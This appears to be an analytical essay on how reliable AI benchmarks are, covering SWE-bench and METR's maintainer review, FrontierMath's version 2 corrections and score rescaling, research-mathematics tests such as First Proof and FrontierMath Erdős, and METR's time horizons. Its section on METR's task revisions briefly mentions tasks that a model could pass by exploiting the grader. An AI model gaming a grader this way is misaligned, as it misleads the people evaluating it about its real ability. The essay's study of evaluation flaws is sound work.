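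OpenAI's audit of Verified was mainly about tests that are too strict, but the tests also accept a lot of code that a project wouldn't want. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the hidden tests with the judgement of the people who run the projects. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Of these, 265 had passed the hidden tests.

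The maintainers also reviewed 47 gold patches, which their projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure as the human baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. The maintainers' scores were on average 35 points lower than the hidden-test scores before the adjustment and 24 points lower (standard error 2.7) after it. With the average adjusted gap, a model that scored 70% on the tests would get about 46% from the maintainers and miss a 50% milestone.

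Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the issue properly. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than the Claude models.

METR doesn't conclude that models can't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Better prompts might remove many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study is from 2025, so the size of the gap for current models is unknown. In METR's data, the gap appeared to grow by 9.6 points a year, but this estimate falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis includes only models that led the field at their release.

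One of METR's results seems to contradict OpenAI's audit. The maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the hidden tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. If the tests were as strict as OpenAI believes, they should have found more. But 27 issues is a small sample, and the true rate could be as high as 19%. The maintainers also had a higher standard than the tests, so they would have turned down some patches that worked. Older models also fail many tasks for ordinary reasons, even where the tests are unfair. Finally, OpenAI's engineers assessed whether a test could reject a correct solution, not how often it did.

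Newer benchmarks try to grade both function and quality. Senior SWE-Bench, from Snorkel AI, publishes a basic solve rate and a "tasteful" one, which adds a judge's opinion of the code and criteria about its design. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, gives these results:

| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
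| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first under one grader and last under the other on the same tasks. It is the only model that scores above 50%, and it does so only on the basic rate.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) addresses the faults in the tests more directly. Engineers wrote its 100 tasks specifically for testing, and the graders include conditions that a maintainer would require before merging. Before release, each grader had to give full marks to the reference solution and none to the unmodified code. Nearly half of the tasks also come with extra patches that the grader must classify correctly. Some are valid alternatives, which would expose an overly strict test like the one in pylint-4551, and others are lazy or adversarial, which would expose a weak test. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6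 Astra 63.7%, too close to rank the two models. Pigott chose the final tasks because they were hard for current models, so these scores can't be compared with the 97% on Verified.

Writing new tasks doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that valid solutions failed hidden tests on DeepSWE, whose tasks are also original. Some of the model's solutions checked their inputs more thoroughly than the reference solution did. Anthropic has an interest in blaming the tests for its model's failures, and it didn't say how many tasks were affected.

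### Developers that still report the benchmarks

The best argument for keeping an old benchmark is that it allows comparison with earlier models. If two models take the same faulty tests, the faults may largely cancel out. Repairs to Terminal-Bench, for example, raised scores but hardly changed the ranking. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it said that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 remained after excluding problems that showed signs of memorization. ddxgz objects in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* that Anthropic still published the full score and did not identify the excluded problems. The argument is also weaker for comparing models from different companies, because those models may have memorized different amounts of the benchmark.

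A high score on Verified is still informative. Brand and Denain argued in 2025 that saturation would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on their own. This seems roughly right if "fix" means passing the tests, although contamination makes the claim less certain for unfamiliar code. METR likewise recommends treating benchmarks as one piece of evidence, and doesn't suggest abandoning them.

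Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports Verified scores of 95.5% for Mythos 5 and 95.0% for Fable 5. Its September system card leaves Verified out of the summary of results but still includes Pro, with scores of 81.2% for Fable 5.1 and 79.2% for Opus 5. In November Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, listed Pro scores reported by developers: 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, 67.7% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, 65.7% for a preview of Hy4 and 62.1% for GLM-5.2.

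The top score is much lower on Scale AI's own leaderboard for Pro, which runs every model in the same scaffold. According to Morph, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led it in November with 61.5%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 59.1%. The leaderboard probably doesn't include the newest Claude models yet, so the 28-point gap between its top score and the one above reflects differences in both scaffolds and models. Still, if Scale AI's leaderboard were the resolution source for a milestone of 70% on Pro, the milestone would remain unmet four months after OpenAI declared the benchmark too broken to recommend.

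## The correction of FrontierMath

OpenAI responded to faulty tasks by abandoning SWE-bench Verified and then SWE-Bench Pro. Epoch AI repaired its own benchmark instead. In a notice dated 11 May 2026 on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page, the organisation reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. Its staff believed that most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a thorough human review. Version 2 followed on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the number of problems corrected and removed:

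| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

The 147 faulty problems are about 30 more than a third of 350, so later checking must have found errors that the first pass missed. Faulty Tier 4 problems were apparently harder to repair, since Epoch removed 7 of 19, compared with only 5 of 128 in Tiers 1–3.

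### What counted as an error

A model answers a FrontierMath problem by submitting a short Python function, and a script compares its output with a stored answer. A mistake in the problem statement, the stored answer or the script can therefore give a correct solution a score of zero.

One of the few public problems, PLD1, had a mistake in its statement. Several models returned 281718171540, which was the right answer to the problem as written but not to the one the author intended. Epoch AI fixed the statement in January 2026 but did not change the old scores, because the public problems are only illustrations.

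Epoch found errors in two Tier 4 problems the same month, while testing GPT-5.2 Pro. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the model solved 15 of the 48 private problems, or 31%. Staff ran the test by hand on the ChatGPT website because the API kept timing out.

One of the two problems had an error in its grader, so Epoch regraded the answers that models had already submitted. The answers from GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 at three effort settings turned out to be correct. The other problem had an error in its statement, so the models had answered the wrong question and regrading could not help. Epoch instead gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort solved it, but GPT-5.2 at the higher "xhigh" setting did not.

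Two problems account for 4.2 percentage points on a 48-problem test, which is a large difference when models have similar scores. GPT-5 Pro had earlier set a record of 13% by solving one more problem than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* noted that this lead was not statistically significant. Epoch marked the January corrections by changing the version number from 1.1.3 to 1.1.4. Under Terminal-Bench's numbering rule, such a small version change would mean that old scores were still valid, but the FrontierMath corrections had changed them.

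### Why expert review missed so many errors

Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity before the benchmark's launch. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20, which they considered comparable to the error rate of ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* put the known uncorrected errors at 2% and assumed a true rate of 10% to be conservative.

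Bad luck in the sample can't explain the difference between 5% and 42%. If the true rate was 42%, the chance of finding at most one error in a sample of 20 problems is about one in 3,500. A decline in quality after the launch is also unlikely to explain it. FrontierMath had 180 problems in late November 2024. If only 5% of those were faulty, 119 of the 120 problems that Epoch later added to Tiers 1–3 would have to be faulty to reach the total. So the second reviewers must have missed most of the errors.

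The main reason is probably the difficulty of the problems. Solving one takes so long that a reviewer is likely to follow the author's solution instead of working out their own, and may then accept the same wrong step. Epoch also wanted problems whose answers nobody could guess, so the answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, and a slip anywhere in the derivation usually produces a completely wrong one.

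When the best models solved under 2% of FrontierMath's problems, their disagreement with a stored answer was little evidence against it. Once models could solve half of Tiers 1–3, agreement among several strong models on a different answer became a good reason to recheck the stored one. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder have since used this method on MMLU, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They compared 12 models' answers to 5,406 questions, and the models' shared answer proved correct in 61 of the 69 disputed cases. Human review is still necessary, since copying the shared answer into the key for all 69 could have introduced as many as eight mistakes.

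If Epoch's review worked in a similar way, it would have found errors most easily in problems that models can solve. Any remaining errors would then be concentrated in problems that models still fail, where they are easy to mistake for a lack of ability.

### Scores before and after

*FrontierMath v2* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy Digital Applied, collects Tier 4 scores for two systems on both versions of the benchmark. The numbers of solved problems below are calculated from the percentages.

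| System | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 35.4% (17 of 48) | 72.5% (29 of 40) |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% (23 of 48) | 75.6% (31 of 41) |

Version 2 has 41 private problems in Tier 4, so GPT-5.5's score apparently leaves one out. The standard errors on version 2 are about 7 points.

At a threshold of 50%, both systems failed on version 1 and passed on version 2. A higher threshold, such as 70%, may have been out of reach for any model on version 1. If no model could get credit for a faulty problem, the highest possible score on that version was 57% in Tiers 1–3 and about 60% in Tier 4.

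The order of the models is much less sensitive to such errors. If $e$ is the share of faulty problems and $s$ is a model's success rate on sound ones, then

$$\text{version 1 score} = (1 - e)\,s.$$

The errors lower every model's score by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. Digital Applied reports that Epoch found similar rankings and higher scores for every model on version 2, as with the repairs to Terminal-Bench.

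Digital Applied concludes from this that the errors affected all models proportionally, but its own figures don't fit that well. GPT-5.5's score doubled, while the co-mathematician's rose by a factor of 1.6. The co-mathematician stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 12.5 points to 3, a gap that chance could easily produce. When models are far apart, their ranking can stay the same after a correction even if the errors affected them unequally, but the order of closely matched models wasn't reliable on either version.

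Claude Fable 5 scored highest on Tier 4 in June, with 88%, ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro with 78%. The two were effectively tied on Tiers 1–3, at 87.0% and 87.7%. These scores are evidence that the repairs worked. Fable 5 solved 36 of the 41 private Tier 4 problems, so at most five could still be impossible, compared with 19 of 48 before. But this reasoning fails if reviewers wrongly changed some stored answers to match the models' answers. From the day it came out, version 2 also had little room to separate the best models, because their scores were already so high.

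### Converting an old score

Epoch hasn't tested every old model on version 2. To use the old results in its composite index, Epoch AI rescales them so that the highest possible score becomes 100%:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{version 1 score}}{1 - \text{error rate}}.$$

The error rates are 43% for Tiers 1–3 and 40% for Tier 4. The Tier 4 rate is higher than the 38% in the table of corrections, probably because Epoch counted only private problems (19 of 48, or 39.6%).

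For GPT-5.5, the rule gives 35.4 ÷ 0.60 = 59%, which is 13.5 points below the actual score of 72.5%. For the co-mathematician, it gives 80%, about 4 points above the actual score of 75.6%.

The problem counts show how large the error for GPT-5.5 is. If all 19 faulty problems were private, version 2 contains 29 unchanged private problems and 12 corrected ones. If GPT-5.5's 17 original successes were all on unchanged problems and it solved the same 17 again, it must have solved all 12 corrected problems to reach 29 successes. At a success rate of 59%, that would happen about once in 600 tries.

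The co-mathematician's scores don't suggest that the corrected problems were easier than the rest, as they might have been, especially if the review found errors mainly in problems that models could solve. If the co-mathematician also repeated its 23 original successes, it solved 8 of the 12 corrected problems (67%) and 79% of the unchanged ones.

More likely, GPT-5.5 didn't repeat its earlier results exactly. A fresh run can succeed on problems that the model failed before, and the sample is small. Under Wang's proposed model of chance variation, the standard error of the difference between the rescaled score and the new one is about 9 points. A gap as large as GPT-5.5's would then occur about one time in eight even with no difference in difficulty.

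Differences in test conditions may also have contributed to the score changes. Epoch's published prompt and token limit are the same for both versions, but Digital Applied warns that the figures were reported at different times and treats the changes as only a rough guide. It also notes that the co-mathematician's version 1 run had no compute limit, unlike the other models' runs. Regrading GPT-5.5's stored answers would remove the effect of a new run where Epoch had corrected only the answer or the script, but problems whose statements had changed would still need new attempts.

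The rule has another weakness on Tiers 1–3. The table below applies it to version 1 scores that Epoch AI published.

| Model | Part | Version 1 | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 38% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Tier 4 | 19% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 31% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 50% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 38% | 63% |

GPT-5.4 Pro's rescaled score on Tiers 1–3 is as high as the best version 2 scores from June, which newer models achieved. It may have been that good, but the rule gives too high a score if models sometimes got credit for faulty problems. For example, a model could find the intended answer even if the problem statement was unclear. If GPT-5.4 Pro passed one in ten of the faulty problems, its success rate on the sound ones was 80% rather than 88%.

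By October 2025, models had probably passed some of the faulty problems. By then, 57% of FrontierMath's problems had been solved by at least one model, and the review later found 58% to be sound. If all of the solved problems were sound, almost no sound problems were left unsolved. Yet GPT-5.4 later solved Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI had never seen a model solve.

Rescaling also magnifies other errors in the old score. Gemini 3 Pro's standard error on Tier 4 rises from 6 points to 10. In Grok 4's Tier 4 run, connection errors affected 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally marked those as incorrect, which dividing the score by 0.60 doesn't fix.

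This error matters less for a composite index than for a threshold, because the index combines many benchmarks and Epoch uses only the version 2 score when a model has both. GPT-5.2 Pro's 31% on Tier 4 converts to 52%, just above a 50% milestone, but the standard error after rescaling is 11 points, so the converted score is too uncertain to show whether the model would have passed.

### Who may correct a benchmark

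Epoch wrote FrontierMath with mathematicians, runs the tests, and decided which problems were wrong. It has the access and expertise to do so, and correcting 42% of its own problems reflected poorly on it. But almost all the problems are secret, so outsiders can't check the corrections. OpenAI's access to most of the solutions put it in a better position than its competitors to notice errors.

A developer has a more obvious conflict of interest when it audits a test used to judge its own models, as OpenAI did with SWE-Bench Pro. An independent reviewer with confidential access would be better in both cases. Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch had launched Benchmark Reviews in October 2026 to audit AI benchmarks and publish information on their quality. That could provide outside scrutiny of other organisations' tests, but someone other than Epoch would have to review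 FrontierMath.

Epoch keeps the version 1 results online, on pages labelled "old". This is sensible because the scores still accurately record how models did on the old problems, and some forecasting questions depend on them. But their interpretation has to change. GPT-5.5 scored 35% on version 1 of Tier 4, and anyone who concluded that it could solve only about a third of such problems was wrong. Claims that a model did or didn't reach a milestone on version 1 should keep the version number, and new claims about ability should rest on a new run if the model is still available.

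*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Burnham, 2026) describes Epoch's next mathematics benchmark, which uses proofs instead of stored answers. For each of its 68 open problems, a model must submit a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. The remaining risk is that a problem is mistranslated into Lean, in which case a model could prove the Lean statement without solving the problem that the mathematician posed. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already translated 50 of the problems, and Epoch directed an AI to translate the other 18. These passed an initial review, but Adamczewski and Burnham caution that they aren't Lean experts and that errors may exist.

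## Tests of research mathematics in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 70% on the third batch of First Proof, and 3% on FrontierMath Erdős. People cite all three as evidence on whether AI can do research mathematics. At a threshold of 50%, Astra passes the first two but not FrontierMath Erdős.

| | FrontierMath Tier 4 | First Proof, third batch | FrontierMath Erdős |
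|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the problems | Experts wrote them for the test | Mathematicians' own research | Problems that Paul Erdős posed or studied |
| Number of problems | 43 | 10 | 68 |
| Solutions known beforehand | Yes | Yes | No |
| What the model submits | A number or other object | A written proof | A proof or disproof in Lean |
| Grader | A script | Two or three referees per proof | A proof checker |
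| Astra's score | 98% | 70% | 3% |

### Problems that mathematicians had already solved

The 98% is OpenAI's own figure. It must refer to version 2 of FrontierMath, because the faulty problems in version 1 would have limited any model to about 60%. One wrong answer on the 41 private problems would give 98%. But Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI has only 28 of the original private problems, and 27 correct answers out of 28 would be 96%. So the score is either an average over several runs or includes problems that OpenAI can't see, which Epoch would have had to run. Epoch AI's *AI in math* broadly supports the high score, reporting a record 170 for Astra on an index of mathematics benchmarks.

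A score this close to the maximum is good evidence that Astra can find the answers to very hard problems. But the script only compares answers, so a model gets the same credit for a lucky shortcut as for a valid argument.

First Proof grades the argument itself. Mathematicians send the organisers results that they have proved but not published, with proofs of at most 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) explains that the organisers choose ten after a round of refereeing and give each AI system one attempt per problem. In October each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts then met at Carnegie Mellon University to grade the anonymised proofs for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work, according to First Proof (2026). Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, as *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026)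 notes, and a proof passed if its average was at least 0.5. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives the number of passes:

| System | Models it uses | Problems passed |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, Astra Pro, two Claude models, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Itself | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

ProofCouncil, a scaffold from an academic team, breaks a problem into steps, checks the work and calls Astra and other models many times. It passed two more problems than Astra alone, but its run cost $1,888 compared with Astra's $36, or about $930 for each extra problem. First Proof concludes that more computing can significantly improve on a single query to Astra. ProofCouncil also passed two more problems than OpenAI's model in the previous batch, which makes its advantage more credible. But the other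 models may have contributed to that advantage, so it can't be attributed solely to running Astra for longer. MerLean, which also uses Astra, passed only four problems, three fewer than Astra alone.

Ten problems are too few to rank these systems with confidence. If Astra's true success rate on such problems were 50%, it would still pass seven or more out of ten about one time in six. At the same rate, ProofCouncil would pass nine or more only about one time in 90.

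The ranking also depends on the scoring rule. First Proof introduced negative scores to discourage wrong answers. Siege declined five problems, scoring 0 on each, and passed three of the five it submitted. If a pass were worth 1 point and a failure −1, Siege would finish with 1 point and MerLean with −2, the reverse of their order in the table.

ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the second batch, whose results appeared in June in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026). This is weak evidence of progress, because the organisers had changed both the problems and the scoring rules. *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two batches for this reason. The best score in June was also slightly unclear. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gave it as six or seven, possibly because referees in that batch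 could ask for minor or major revisions.

A correct proof can still be poorly cited or poorly explained. The October reviewers found adequate citations in only 4 of Astra's 10 solutions and in 7 of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition.

Expert grading is also hard to repeat for each new system. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* later tested its own system on the ten problems. It used a language model to compare the results with the published answers and didn't have the proofs reviewed, so the results aren't comparable with Astra's score of seven.

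### Open problems

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős from problems that were still open in August 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that he looked for the most difficult and interesting ones, and that a human's solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

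His selection greatly affects what a percentage means. In May, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reported that an agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%. That is close to Astra's 3%, but the 353 were simply the statements that contributors had already translated into Lean, including variants and parts of problems. By Adamczewski and Bloom's count, the agent unambiguously resolved only four of the numbered problems.

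Open problems have no answer key. Epoch's previous benchmark of open problems therefore asked for objects that a program could check, such as graphs or algorithms, but Epoch estimates that 10% to 40% of those tasks are impossible. In FrontierMath Erdős, a model may prove either a conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture doesn't make the task impossible. A program called Comparator then checks that the submission proves exactly the original statement from Lean's standard axioms, so a model can't, for example, redefine a term to make the conjecture trivial.

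Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access but could search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. A pre-release version of Astra resolved two of the conjectures. Four other models resolved none: OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

One of the two was problem 126, which concerns how many primes divide at least one sum of two different numbers from a set of $n$ positive whole numbers. Erdős and Paul Turán showed in 1934 that, for any such set, this count grows at least as fast as $\log n$. Erdős later asked for a better bound, and Astra proved one that grows as $\sqrt{n}$.

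Astra nearly got credit for a third problem. It disproved problem 1, which dates from 1931, but Epoch excluded this success because it cost $405, which was over budget. With a limit of $500, Astra's score would have been 4%. Epoch had metered the run at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, about half as high as Astra's, because OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices yet. As a result, Astra's failed attempts really cost between $545 and $572 each.

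The 3% result is unlikely to be a fluke of one run. Counting Epoch's later attempts, Astra solved problem 74 six times out of six and problem 126 four times out of four, each time for less than $300. The other four models failed on both. Larger budgets and repeated attempts brought Astra's total to five conjectures, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures produced no solutions.

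Lean partly explains why Astra did so much worse here than in First Proof. Budget can't explain it, because Astra's attempts in First Proof cost an average of $3.60 per problem. Adamczewski and Burnham cite the unit distance conjecture, another Erdős problem, which an OpenAI model had disproved in May. The written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) estimates very roughly that AI companies spent an average of $110 to solve an open problem and $940 to formalise a solution in Lean. On those figures, formalising a typical solution would by itself exceed Epoch's limit.

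The choice of problems probably matters more. Every problem in First Proof had a proof of at most 12 pages that its contributor had already found. Most of Bloom's conjectures had received a great deal of attention for decades, but nobody had proved them.

### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers, sorted into 372 groups of results. They came from an unreleased internal model, so they are not evidence about Astra. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech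 and colleagues regard as normal for mathematics at this level.

The 372 results amount to 9% of the problems posed, or about 6% excluding special cases and other partial results. Leech and colleagues give a success rate of 45% for an earlier OpenAI announcement. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse, because OpenAI chose the problems each time.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average computing per result as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues convert, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000. That excludes failed attempts. If those cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent between about $1,000 and $11,000 per result. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate about $10,000 per solution for Astra on their benchmark, so the two costs may be similar.

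The most striking results may have cost much more. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. OpenAI said that this result didn't come from its standard procedure. Binder estimates a cost of $2.7 million for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

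### Success lists and success rates

Terence Tao argued in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that most evidence of AI doing research mathematics did not come from controlled conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom set out his four criticisms and add a fifth, the lack of comparisons between models. Their benchmark and First Proof handle most of these problems better than the October release does:

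| Criticism | October release | First Proof | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures go unreported | Approximate total of problems posed | All results published | All results published |
| Costs are unknown | Average per result | Total for each system | Limit and costs published |
| Human help is unclear | Ten prompts published | No human input | No human input |
| The solution may already exist | Varies by problem | Solved but unpublished | Open in August 2026 |
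| Models aren't compared | One unreleased model | Five systems | Five models |

The first criticism is that "successes are announced and failures are not". For example, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) describes the company's August results as a selection, which can show that a model sometimes succeeds, but not how often. The October release was better in this respect because OpenAI gave a total.

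It was also clearer about human help. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most of the October results came from one prompt to one agent. Outsiders can check this for only the ten results whose prompts OpenAI published. A prompt can contain a useful idea from a mathematician, so publishing the other prompts would help show how much of the work the model did.

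According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The solutions were already in the literature. Testing on open problems prevents a model from copying a complete solution, but Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee the solution will contain a new idea. Even a famous problem may need only a small, overlooked change to a known method.

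A list of successes and a fixed test also respond differently to effort. If a model solves each problem with probability $p$, then $n$ problems yield about $np$ solutions, and the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

At Astra's rate of 2 in 68, a company that posed 4,000 problems of similar difficulty could expect about 118 solutions. That list would be extraordinary, even though the model would have failed on 97% of the problems. A model with a true success rate of 3% would score zero on a set of 68 problems about 13% of the time, so a zero on a fixed test doesn't prove that a model can never solve such a problem.

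### Which versions of the milestone AI has reached

AI can solve open problems that matter to mathematicians. One checked proof is enough to establish this, and Astra resolved two of Bloom's conjectures without human guidance. AI has since helped resolve more famous problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of internal Claude models. Binder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100, including five of the top ten, had been resolved in the six months to December. Only about a fifth of the AI results in the top 300 were explicit counterexamples, so models are doing more than finding exceptions.

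Binder's list makes selective reporting less of a problem, because the mathematical literature determined which problems were on it. But the count covers everyone's efforts, with no common budget, and includes problems that people solved with heavy AI assistance, so it can't be read as any one model's success rate.

AI systems can also usually prove short, unpublished research results. ProofCouncil's nine passes are strong evidence for this, while Astra's seven make it only probable that one query to one model can usually do the same. The systems' citations and exposition are still too weak for them to reliably write papers a journal would want.

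It remains disputed whether AI can solve most of the important open problems it is given. In September Adamczewski and Burnham called AI breakthroughs "real but still fairly uncommon". Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October, and links many of the solutions to OpenAI's October release. Astra's score stayed at 3% because solutions from outside the benchmark's official runs don't count. Neither figure is a success rate for the best systems at the end of 2026, since the 17 solutions include everyone's work and the 3% comes from a September model run on a small budget.

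Later scores will be harder to compare. Epoch can exclude problems whose solutions were published early enough to be in a model's training data. Removing all 17 would leave 51 conjectures, on which Astra's official score is zero. A new model that scored 3% on those 51 would have done better on them than Astra did in September.

Researchers also disagree about how much of mathematics these tests cover. In August, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use, up from 4% in April, but Epoch AI found that only 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. In all three tests, people had already chosen the question, but Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds discovering the right lemma (an intermediate result) much harder than proving it.

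## METR's time horizon and its revisions

A score of 3% or 98% means little unless the reader knows how hard the problems were. METR, the non-profit that had maintainers review SWE-bench patches, instead measures a model's ability by how long tasks take humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time.

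A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. A model usually finishes a four-hour task several times faster than a person would, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean the model can run unattended for four hours.

### From successes and failures to hours

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can grade them. To find out how long a task takes, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no reliable timing, it usually relies on an expert's estimate. A model then attempts every task several times in a scaffold, and METR fits a curve to the results. METR gives the formula in a technical note from March 2026:

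$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of success, $t$ is the task's length in human time and $h$ is the model's 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly $p$ falls as tasks get longer. If $t = h$, the difference between the logs is zero, so $p$ is 50%.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length (about 0.87 in natural logs). A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the model's chance of success is $\sigma(1.2)$, or 77%. On an eight-hour task it is 35%. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural log of 4 is 1.39, so the task has to be 1.39 ÷ 0.6 = 2.31 doublings shorter than the horizon:

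$$4 \text{ hours} \times 2^{-2.31} \approx 48 \text{ minutes}.$$

The claim that this model "can do half-day tasks" holds at 50% reliability but not at 80%. On the same curve, its 99% horizon would be just over a minute.

METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not a 99% horizon. In January 2026, METR estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If faulty tasks limited every model's success rate to 98%, every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

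Even the 50% figure is easy to misread as the model's chance of success on each task. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, roughly its time horizon. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again would not help on many tasks of that length.

### Time Horizon 1.1

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 with 170 tasks. In January 2026 it replaced that suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and revised the task definition, the human time estimate or both for another 53. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors or tasks that a model could pass by exploiting the grader. METR also switched its testing software from Vivaria, which it had built, to Inspect, an open-source program from the UK's AI Security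 Institute.

METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. These are some of the 50% horizons, in minutes:

| Model | Version 1 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |

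GPT-5 would have missed a three-hour horizon milestone by 42 minutes on version 1 and passed it by 34 minutes on version 1.1. The new estimates generally fall inside the old confidence intervals, which were wide; GPT-5's ran from 68 to 281 minutes.

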